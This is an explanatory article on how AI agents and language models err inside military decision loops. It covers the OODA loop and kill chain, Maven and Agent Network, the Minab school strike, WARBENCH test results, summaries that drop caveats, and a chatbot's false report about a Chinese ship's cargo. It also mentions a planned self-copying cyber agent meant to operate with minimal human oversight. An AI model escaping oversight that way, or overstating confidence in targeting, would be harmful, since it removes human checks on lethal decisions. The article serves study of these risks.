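# How AI agents fail inside fast military decision loops

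## What does an AI agent do in a military decision loop?

A decision loop is a repeated cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, in which each action changes what there is to observe next. Armed forces run these loops at every level, from a gun crew tracking a missile to a headquarters planning a campaign, and they have begun to put AI agents in them. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take in information, choose a series of steps and carry them out with tools, without a person directing each one. The model is now usually a large language model, which is software that learned to read and write from vast amounts of text. The tools may be a database search, a map program or camera controls.

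### The OODA loop and the kill chain

The best-known model of a military decision loop is OODA (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed with fighter pilots in mind. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, describes the original setting as a duel between evenly matched aircraft, with few inputs to consider. The pilot observes a change, orients (makes sense of it using training, experience and culture), decides on a manoeuvre and flies it. By then the other aircraft has moved, and the loop begins again. Boyd held that a pilot could dominate the fight by completing the loop faster than the opponent. Armies, businesses and software firms have since applied the model to almost any kind of contest.

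The kill chain is a narrower sequence of steps, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The American version has six steps: find, fix (establish what and where the object is), track, target (choose a response and get permission), engage, and assess. Finding and tracking are mostly observation, engagement is action, and assessment supplies observations for the next round. Interpretation happens somewhere between fixing and targeting, and it is easy to rush because it has no step of its own.

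In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone at 14:00 films a pickup truck parked under trees, 300 metres from a bridge that supply convoys use. Image-recognition software marks the truck. An agent monitoring the feed could compare the image with yesterday's, detect that the truck is new, and send a second drone with a better camera. It could then record the truck's coordinates and follow it from camera to camera if it drives off. So far, these tasks all belong to observation, or to "find, fix and track".

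A language model has the most to do during orientation. The agent could search earlier reports, intercepted signals and lists of friendly vehicles, then report in two sentences that a pickup, probably carrying a mortar, has taken position near the convoy route. Many of the people later in the loop will read those two sentences and never see the film. Tools of this kind exist. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, described a "Spot Report Agent" for the security staff of the football World Cup. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, he said it cut about 20 minutes of reporting work to 90 seconds.

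To support a decision, the agent could list options (wait, look again, reroute the convoy, send a patrol, strike), check each against the map of protected sites and propose a weapon. With the right access, it could also act on the decision by sending the convoy its new route or, in principle, passing a strike order to a gun battery. Afterwards, it could compare pictures from before and after and file a report. If the truck belonged to a farmer, the report may still list a destroyed mortar, and the next search of earlier reports will return that error.

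### Agents, decision support and the place of the person

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends options but leaves the action to a person. In practice, the same system can also be an agent. Software that decides for itself which databases to search, which drone to move and which reports to leave out is acting as an agent when it gathers information, even if a colonel gives every strike order. The colonel's decision then depends on a series of smaller choices by the software that nobody approved.

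People can have one of three positions in relation to such a system. In the most familiar one, which soldiers call a human "in the loop", a person approves each action before it happens. The phrase can be used loosely, though. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank of Army Cyber Command said in October 2026 that a human in the loop safeguards all the work of its AI agents. He also described, in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, machine teams that check in with the human team daily. A daily check may be sound management, but it is not clearly the same as approving each action.

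With a human "on the loop", the machine proceeds unless somebody stops it. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) present the move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" as a key theme of the plan that their company, Scale AI, is offering the Pentagon. A person can stop a wrong action only if the action takes longer than the person needs to notice that it is wrong.

In the remaining arrangement, a person sets the conditions for action before the loop starts. White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that Boyd's circle is becoming a straight line from prediction to action, in which software computes a single expected outcome with a confidence score and the action follows without a further human decision once the score passes a preset threshold. White's examples are the Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome air defences, and Ukrainian drones that complete an attack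 on their own under heavy jamming. These systems are not AI agents in the sense used here, because each does one job and does not plan a series of steps, but the arrangement would suit agents just as well. A commander who sets the threshold at 90 per cent before an operation has in effect already decided about the truck by the bridge. Even if the scores are accurate, up to one in ten of the actions they trigger will be based on a wrong prediction.

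### What is in use and what is planned

The evidence here is mostly statements by officials and vendors about their own systems, and press reports based on those statements. It shows what the systems are for and roughly how many people use them, but almost nothing about how often the systems are wrong.

The main American system in use is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project to run image recognition on drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, drawing on Palantir's public demonstrations, describes a platform that takes in more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. The software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a component called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes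 which weapon to assign to each target. Maven covers the kill chain from finding to targeting.

Use of Maven grew quickly during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Pentagon official James Mazol as saying that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Stanley presented this figure as a success, but it measures output and does not count mistakes. The campaign also included a strike on a school in Minab, and Maven's role in that strike is disputed.

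Maven uses language models for decision support. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cites people familiar with the work, who told the BBC that satellite and drone material went to Anthropic's Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Scientific American wrote that Claude summarised but "can't pull a trigger". After a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, the Pentagon confirmed in October 2026 that it had stopped using the company's products. In an interview reported in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He said the change had not disrupted operations. Even if that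 is true, models differ in the errors they make, and whatever operators had learned about Claude's errors may not apply to its replacements.

Maven also uses agents in the strict sense, at least in logistics. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 tools in the first two weeks of the Iran campaign, some of them with a Palantir product for running groups of agents. One tool gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. About half of the tools remain in use. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* notes that all this comes from a single official, and nobody has independently confirmed the time savings.

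So far, the public knows about the Agent Network mainly through announcements. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, listed it among seven "pace-setting projects" in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. The strategy describes agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", with a first demonstration by military users due within six months. The department announced the launch on 25 June in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. This is the same project as the agentic targeting tool that newspapers reported that month. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". The department added that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets, which is a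 narrower role than the "kill chain execution" described in the January strategy.

MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that Agent Network will first be used for military decision-making and "predictive targeting", with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. The department promised rigorous testing "throughout development and fielding", so some testing will presumably happen when commanders already have the system. In August, Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* still described how the Pentagon "plans to deploy" it. No public account shows that the network's options have influenced a real strike, and none gives an error rate.

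Other projects are further from use. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help battalions and small units make decisions after losing contact with their commanders, according to an American audit summarised in AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*. Army Cyber Command wants an agent, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, that would enter enemy networks, copy itself and "operate with minimal human oversight", but Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) found no sign yet of a working tool. Staff across the department have already made their own agents for jobs from image analysis to drafting reports, more than 100,000 of them in five weeks according to one unnamed source. An intelligence security official says in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*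 that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. These small agents may matter as much as the well-known ones, since a report that one of them drafted can end up in front of a commander.

### Where the time pressure comes from

The speed of an incoming weapon sets some of the deadlines. A missile at the speed of sound covers about 340 metres a second, so a ship that detects it 20 kilometres away has just under a minute to respond, and a gun that can reach only the last kilometre and a half has about four seconds. No person can deliberate in four seconds, which is why the air defences on White's list have automatic modes. Moving targets usually allow more time. If the pickup truck leaves at 60 kilometres an hour, it will have gone 20 kilometres by the time someone finishes a report that takes 20 minutes to write, but only a kilometre and a half if the report takes 90 seconds.

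American forces used to need minutes between sighting a target and firing on it, and now aim for seconds. The published figures deserve some caution, because *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026) gives the new interval as "milliseconds" in one sentence and as seconds in another.

Planning is slower and takes days or weeks. Tadross and Jonker say a full war plan takes two years. The time pressure here comes less from physics than from commanders, who want to move before the enemy does and want more targets. Sankar claims that preparing 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If the claim is right, that person has a little over 14 seconds for each strike. The targets themselves don't require this pace. Many are buildings that will still be there next week, so commanders could set a later deadline.

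### Is faster better?

Hegseth made the bluntest case for speed in the January strategy, which says that military AI is a race, that "speed wins", and that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered monthly reports on how fast each project is deployed and how fast operations cycle. These two kinds of speed are easy to confuse, but a good argument for one need not support the other, because fast deployment reduces the time for testing and fast operations reduce the time for thinking.

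There is a good argument for fast cycling beyond missile defence, because information goes out of date. Tadross and Jonker complain that war plans are often obsolete by the time somebody prints them, and they compare an army with agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. They sell agents, but their complaint about stale plans does not depend on that. Slow decisions also cause errors, which tend to go unnoticed because nobody blames a machine for them.

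Daniels doubts the chess comparison's assumption that each of the three moves is sensible, for several reasons. Quick decisions are not necessarily good ones, and the best moment to act depends on what the adversary is doing, so a force can speed through its own loop until it has little to do with the enemy's. It is also unclear whether a model of one pilot against another works for a headquarters, where many people and systems cycle at different rates and depend on each other's output. A false observation also does more damage when action follows quickly. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation and the machines responded poorly to signals of de-escalation. A wargame is weak evidence about real wars, but there is little stronger evidence on this subject.

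White thinks the move to prediction and action is already under way and partly necessary, but worries that an AI system can forecast what will happen without understanding why. An enemy who learns what triggers the system can set it off deliberately. White wants commanders to require near-certainty in a murky crisis, accept less certainty in fast defence, and default to restraint when in doubt.

A more basic objection, made by a reader replying to White's essay, is that the enthusiasts have misread Boyd. The reader argues that orientation in Boyd's mature model is more than a second step. It runs continuously, determines what people notice, and includes the willingness to discard a picture of the situation that no longer fits. Software that fuses sensor feeds into one display improves observation but does not orient anybody, and a staff that treats the display as the finished interpretation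 has skipped orientation, which Boyd cared about most.

This is a little one-sided as history, since Boyd did say that the faster pilot wins, but it seems right as a warning about agents. If the interpretation is wrong, a faster loop gets to the wrong action sooner, and an agent that writes "probably carrying a mortar" is doing the orienting for everyone who reads it. Speed in the early steps could help if people used the time saved on the later ones. Hetrick said that his reporting tool gave officials more time to coordinate their response. Commanders could use the 18 minutes saved on the truck near the bridge to take a second look at it, or they could move on to the next truck on the list. Monthly reports on cycle time put pressure on them to move on.

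## How do observations mislead an agent?

An AI agent works from records of the world, such as a video frame, a database row or a sentence in a report. If a record is wrong, the agent can reason well from it and still recommend the wrong action. In the case of the truck by the bridge, the records could be wrong before a language model processed them. The picture could be an hour old and the truck gone (stale data). The list of friendly vehicles could lack the truck because an allied militia never registered it (missing data). One informant could report a mortar and another a load of melons (contradictory data). The recognition software could label a farm trailer as a truck (misclassified data).

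Evidence on these faults comes from ordinary military operations and from experiments, which are hard to compare. The operations had people at every step, and much of what the public knows about them comes from unnamed officials. The experiments test language models directly, but on written scenarios.

### Stale data and the school in Minab

A stale record was once correct, but its text doesn't change when the world does. An entry that reads "naval facility" looks the same 15 years after somebody typed it. If the entry has a date, an agent can work out how old it is, but not whether the building has changed since. The date may also be from the last edit, and somebody can edit an entry without looking at the building again.

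On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The fullest account so far is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They describe small failures that added up, with no single catastrophic decision.

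The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. American intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. A wall was then built between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website and was active on social media, but the site's classification did not change.

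At least one intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but the digital tool the analyst used had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, so outdated entries like the one for Minab were probably not rare.

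Nobody seems to have compared the label with any picture, old or new, before the strike. The usual explanation is outdated intelligence, which suggests that the military had no recent picture, but that may not be quite right. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall had been up for at least two years and the playground had been painted, so even the old picture probably contradicted the label. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a newer satellite image, from 1 December 2025, that shows the walled-off school with people in front of it.

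Planners had very little time. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command, which ran the campaign, entered the site and other candidates into the Maven Smart System. The site still had its old classification, and the system included it among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

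Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Hegseth had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one, and planners had decided not to involve it. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it's unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

It is also unclear whether anybody vetted the target. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step on the first day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the operation, but no public account establishes that vetting took place. Making vetting compulsory might prevent the next mistake if Centcom skipped it, but if the school was vetted and still approved as a target, a compulsory check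 would need to be different and better.

Sources differ on how many people died. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. According to Reuters (2026), Iranian officials said in March that the missiles had killed 168 children, but Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths in total. Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Human Rights Watch repeats that figure and matched some of the names on lists of the dead with those on body bags and caskets. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), an Iranian-American journalist objected that nobody outside the Iranian regime had confirmed any total. The American government had not confirmed one either.

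### Was AI to blame?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. A few days earlier, 46 Democratic senators had sent a similar request.

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that they blamed humans, not AI, because people had curated the stale data that went into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, agreed, though he had no inside knowledge. He thought the strike was almost certainly on coordinates that somebody had supplied. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

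The officials involved in the investigation partly blamed how people used the software. They told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often form their own ideas of what such tools do.

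Both sides could be right. People made the error and left it in the database, and Maven then included the school in a list of recommended targets, where it presumably looked as well supported as the naval bases around it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, is harsher on the people and sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

This does not establish that an AI agent failed in Minab. Military Times reports that Claude, the language model then inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, but there is no public evidence of what, if anything, it did with this target. An agent in that role would have received the same entry. It could have looked for a newer image if it had access to a satellite archive, but nothing in the entry would have prompted it to.

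The most important official finding so far is from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission judged the failure to update and verify the intelligence to be more than negligence, because American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also said that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the Pentagon officials' version. If so, the old label was not the only bad input, and the intelligence about the commander may have been quite new.

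The Pentagon has published no findings on the strike. It opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Centcom, and officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the main report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru reported that the causes had still not been named. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the account of the lost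 note and the trusting staff depends on unnamed people whose motives the public cannot check.

### Missing and contradictory data

Missing data is harder to notice than stale data because it leaves nothing to inspect. An empty radar screen looks the same whether the sky is clear or the radar has missed something. To tell the difference, an agent needs to know what the radar can detect, which the screen does not show.

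American soldiers in Kuwait faced this problem on 1 March, a day after the Minab strike. They had been sheltering in bunkers at Port Shuaiba since seven in the morning when a loudspeaker announced an "all clear" at about 9:38. They took off their helmets and went back to work. Some 20 minutes later, an Iranian drone came through the roof of the command post and killed six of them. An Army review, described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), found that neither the radar nor any other defensive measure had detected the drone. No report mentions an AI agent, but whatever the reason for the all-clear, an agent that depended on the same radar would not have detected the drone either.

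An agent can notice contradictory data, unlike the other faults, but only if it receives both of the reports that disagree. The analyst's 2019 note contradicted the target database, but anyone who had only the database saw no conflict. Even an agent that has both reports cannot tell from them alone which is right, because a false report can be as detailed and confidently worded as a true one.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models cope with missing or contradictory information, using 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. In one, government troops are holding a presidential palace and are short of water and ammunition. Rebels have taken a six-storey building that controls the supply road. If the building collapses, it will fall on a maternity hospital with more than 800 people inside. The model has to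 write a plan for reopening the road.

The researchers tested nine models, from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small ones that run on a laptop. The relevant measure is "decision quality", which gives a plan up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces sensibly, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Three AI models scored each plan, and the researchers averaged the scores and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1.

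Li and colleagues tested missing information by removing between 20 and 80 per cent of the sentences from each scenario, and tested contradictions by replacing similar shares of the facts with conflicting reports from sources that seemed credible. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 with the complete scenarios, 0.82 with 20 per cent of the information removed, 0.74 with 40 per cent removed and 0.52 with 60 per cent removed. Contradicting 40 per cent of the information lowered its score by 0.36, to 0.48, while removing the same share lowered it by only 0.10. This makes sense because the facts that remain after a deletion are still true, while a false report leads the agent to plan around something untrue.

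Li and colleagues also read the plans to see what had gone wrong. Once more than 40 per cent of the information was missing, the models relied on whatever simple measure was left and did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification. If details of the terrain and civilian locations were missing but troop counts remained, a plan often just compared troop counts. The researchers call this "heuristic simplification" and warn that it leads to confident but flawed recommendations. When reports conflicted, models tended to choose one arbitrarily and ignore the other.

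This is plausible, but the test may explain part of it. The sample prompt calls for a detailed plan, and the decision-quality rubric has no points for asking a question or waiting for better information. A model that answered only "Where are the civilians?" would presumably have scored close to zero. Some of the decline is also unavoidable, since nobody can choose the right target when the sentence that identifies it is missing. No human officers took the degraded test for comparison, so it's hard to know how much of the drop to 0.52 is due to the models. It would have been useful to score whether each plan identified missing information.

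The test may also be too easy, because Li and colleagues left out sentences at random, whereas an enemy tries to hide the facts that matter most. A commander who lacks one fifth of the information could be worse off than one who lacks half, if that fifth includes the location of the enemy's main force.

The scoring also has weaknesses. All three judges (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were among the models tested, and one of them came first. They agreed with human experts in 85 to 93 per cent of cases on a sample of 27 scenarios, but they were judging whether a plan broke the laws of war, which is easier to put on a checklist than whether the plan was good. *WARBENCH* is a preprint, and newer models have replaced the ones that Li and colleagues tested in January and February 2026, so its exact scores are a poor guide to current systems. The finding that contradictions do greater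 damage is more likely to hold, though someone would need to repeat the test to be sure. The scenarios were also only text, so a model could not send a drone to take another look, as an agent in the field might.

### When recognition software gets the label wrong

Text scenarios also leave out an earlier source of error, misidentified objects, because somebody has already decided what each object is. In the field, recognition software often makes that decision, and an agent may receive only a label and a confidence score, such as "pickup truck, 92 per cent". The agent then has no independent way to check the label, because the score comes from the same software.

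An experimental US Air Force targeting system showed how misleading confidence scores can be. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that the system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data. A commander who had let the system act at a threshold of 90 per cent would have expected it to be wrong in one case out of ten, but it would have been wrong in roughly three out of four.

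The most quoted figures in this field come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times was still using these figures in March 2026. The software has presumably improved since 2024, but there seems to be no newer public figure, so nobody outside the programme can tell by how much.

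More recent evidence from the field is thin. Matviyuk said in March 2026 that automatic targeting on Ukrainian drones captures less than half of targets because most are under camouflage. This is one manufacturer's estimate for small drones in one war. It measures how often the software misses targets, rather than how often it marks harmless objects as targets, so it neither confirms nor updates the Maven figure. Matviyuk expects the software to do better against targets without camouflage, which may include many of Iran's fixed bases. His company still leaves the final strike decision to a human operator.

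Better recognition software could have helped save the school in Minab only if somebody had set it to compare old labels with new pictures. A person could already see the playground in an ordinary satellite picture.

### What could expiry dates and cross-checks have caught?

One way to force that comparison is to give data an expiry date. After a fixed period, the system stops treating an entry as valid until somebody confirms it. An entry for a building might last two years, and one for a parked truck only a few minutes. The period has to start when somebody observes the object, because old information would look new if the period started when somebody typed the entry or copied it into a new report.

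A two-year limit would probably have flagged the school, because the classification was older than the wall and even the imagery was seven years old. But the flag would only have sent the entry to a reviewer, and staff had already reviewed the building several times without correcting it. If a reviewer confirms a wrong entry after a quick look, it gets a recent date and won't be flagged again for another two years.

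Expiry dates also create work when commanders have the least time for it. If half of the 1,000 targets for the first day had expired entries and each took 20 minutes to check, the checks would take about 167 hours. Centcom's civilian-harm team once had ten people, who could do this in roughly two long days. The one person left would need about four weeks. Because buildings don't move, commanders could strike the confirmed targets first and leave the others for later. If they insisted on hitting everything on the first day, staff would be under pressure to override the expiry flags.

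An automatic cross-check compares an entry with other sources and sends any conflict to a person. Some targeting experts suggest checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. This might well have worked in Minab, because the school had been operating openly for years. Connecting the 2019 note to the target database would have been simpler still. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. No one can say how good it is without knowing how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

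Public maps have gaps, especially in poor or closed countries, and an enemy who knows about the check could list a barracks as a school. Two databases may also agree because one was copied from the other. Even a correct warning only reveals a contradiction without resolving it, and the *WARBENCH* results suggest that a language model should not be left to resolve it alone. If the UN mission is right about the commander, neither safeguard would have corrected that intelligence, because a recent report would not have expired and maps don't show where a commander is. A cross-check could still have shown that the building was a school, which should have been enough to stop the strike until somebody looked.

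The drone that hit Port Shuaiba would have got past both safeguards, because there was no record of it to expire or compare. The truck by the bridge might also get past them, because its picture is only minutes old and public maps don't show pickup trucks.

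## What does an agent lose or invent when it summarises?

An AI agent can introduce errors when it shortens records, even if every record is correct. Suppose a headquarters receives 2,000 reports a day of 500 words each, or one million words in total. A person would need about 70 hours to read them without a break. A language model processes text much faster, but its context window limits how much it can work with at once. Many leading models have a window of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 750,000 English words, so a single day's reports would not fit.

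Every search result and map query also takes up space in the agent's context window. When the window fills up, the software around the model usually replaces the oldest part with a summary. The agent then relies on that summary and may not go back to the originals unless something prompts it to.

A summary has to leave things out, and a commander with four minutes to decide needs three accurate sentences more than forty pages. The summary fails when the agent omits information the commander needs or adds claims that weren't in the source.

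### Five faults in one summary

Here is an invented report about the truck by the bridge, somewhat tidier than a real one would be:

> At 14:00, drone film shows a pickup under trees, 300 metres from the bridge. It has a covered load about two metres long, which the analyst cannot identify. Farms in the area use similar trucks. At 14:10, a shopkeeper says by phone that his cousin saw men with a mortar. Two of the shopkeeper's three earlier tips were wrong. At 14:20, district police report a possible mortar near the bridge. Their only source is the shopkeeper. At 14:25, an allied liaison officer passes on the police report.

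An agent might turn it into this:

> A mortar team has taken position near the bridge to attack the next convoy. Drone footage, local police and an allied officer confirm the weapon.

The summary has dropped the caveats that limit how far anyone should trust the claims: nobody could identify the load, farms use similar trucks, and the shopkeeper is usually wrong. Caveats are easy to lose because they don't describe events, so an answer to "what happened at the bridge?" will not include "the analyst cannot identify it".

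The agent inferred the words "to attack the next convoy" and added them to the summary. The report contains nothing about a convoy or anybody's intentions. It's a reasonable guess about a mortar near a supply route, so a reader who knows the area wouldn't find it odd. Analysts make inferences too, and should, but they are supposed to mark them as their own.

The summary also loses provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what steps it passed through. It gives no times and does not mention the shopkeeper. Someone who reads it at 16:00 cannot tell that the drone filmed the truck two hours earlier, or whom to call with a question.

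Overstated confidence is harder to spot, because a summary can keep every sentence and still introduce it. Here "a possible mortar" became "the weapon", and "report" became "confirm". American intelligence agencies try to fix the meaning of such words with a scale, on which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. If a model replaces "likely" with "very likely" to vary its style, the chance of being wrong appears to fall from around one in three to around one in eight.

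Finally, the summary counts one source several times. The police know only what the shopkeeper told them, and the liaison officer knows only what the police reported. The drone film shows no weapon, so all three confirmations depend on a cousin whom nobody has questioned.

The following summary is better and only five words longer than the bad version, though it still leaves out the farms: "One second-hand tip, from a source who is often wrong, puts a mortar near the bridge. Drone film from 14:00 shows a pickup with a load that nobody has identified."

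### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false report that a chatbot had helped to produce. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode.

Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had some intelligence about a Chinese ship's manifest (its cargo list), and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's article in detail, the system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (mostly intercepted communications) from government databases. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear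 weapons programme.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, which military readers are used to relying on.

Commanders began to prepare an interception. Armed troops were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation stopped. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

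At least two of the five faults seem to be present. The claim about the cargo was an invented inference, and the report had lost part of its provenance, since officials apparently learned of the chatbot's role only when they went back to check. The report may also have lost caveats, but nobody has published it, so the public cannot check. Many industrial goods, such as pumps, valves and high-strength steel, have both civilian and nuclear uses. A chatbot might have written, correctly, that some item "could" serve a weapons programme, and the second use of AI might then have removed the "could". This is a guess, and the phrase "entirely false" is slight evidence against it.

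CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That difference may be small. Hindustan Times quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information about which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

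The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command gave the news agency AFP no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general (internal government watchdogs) to investigate this case and the strike on the school in Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, which refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" (plausible but false output). The letter relies on press reports and contains no better evidence, though it may lead to some.

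A person asked the question, accepted the answer and sent the report, so this was a failure in decision support and in its use, not a case of an agent acting alone. Software may still have made an important choice, because in Ynetnews' account the system itself combined the open and secret material, and so would have had some part in selecting the evidence. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot the combined material, and the chatbot only misread it. An investigator would need to know which account is right, because a bad search and a bad reading need different remedies.

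One of CNN's sources said that the error about the ship was not an isolated case. Several veteran intelligence officials said that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Officials also said that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders use it. These are insiders' impressions, without a count of errors to support them.

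### Three reports or one?

Outlets in Israel, India, Singapore and China summarised the CNN story, all relying on CNN, and introduced small changes. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the move to intercept to four sources, but the boarding party and the aircraft to two each. Ynetnews attributes all three details to all four sources. Ynetnews and Schuler attribute both quoted remarks to one person, while the Indian Express and TechRadar divide them between two. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage, which is likely but is missing from the other accounts.

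People may well have made all of these changes without AI. The more serious risk is that a reader who finds the story on nine websites will feel much surer of it than if they had read it on one. All nine depend on CNN, and CNN's four sources may have heard parts of it from one another.

Calculating the effect of counting copies starts with the reliability of a single report. Suppose that 5 per cent of the trucks that park near the bridge carry a mortar. An informant reports a mortar on 80 per cent of the trucks that carry one and 20 per cent of those that don't, so a report is four times as likely when the claim is true. Out of 1,000 trucks, 50 carry a mortar, and the informant reports 40 of them. The informant also falsely reports a mortar on 190 of the other 950. A report is therefore right in 40 cases out of 230, or about 17 per cent.

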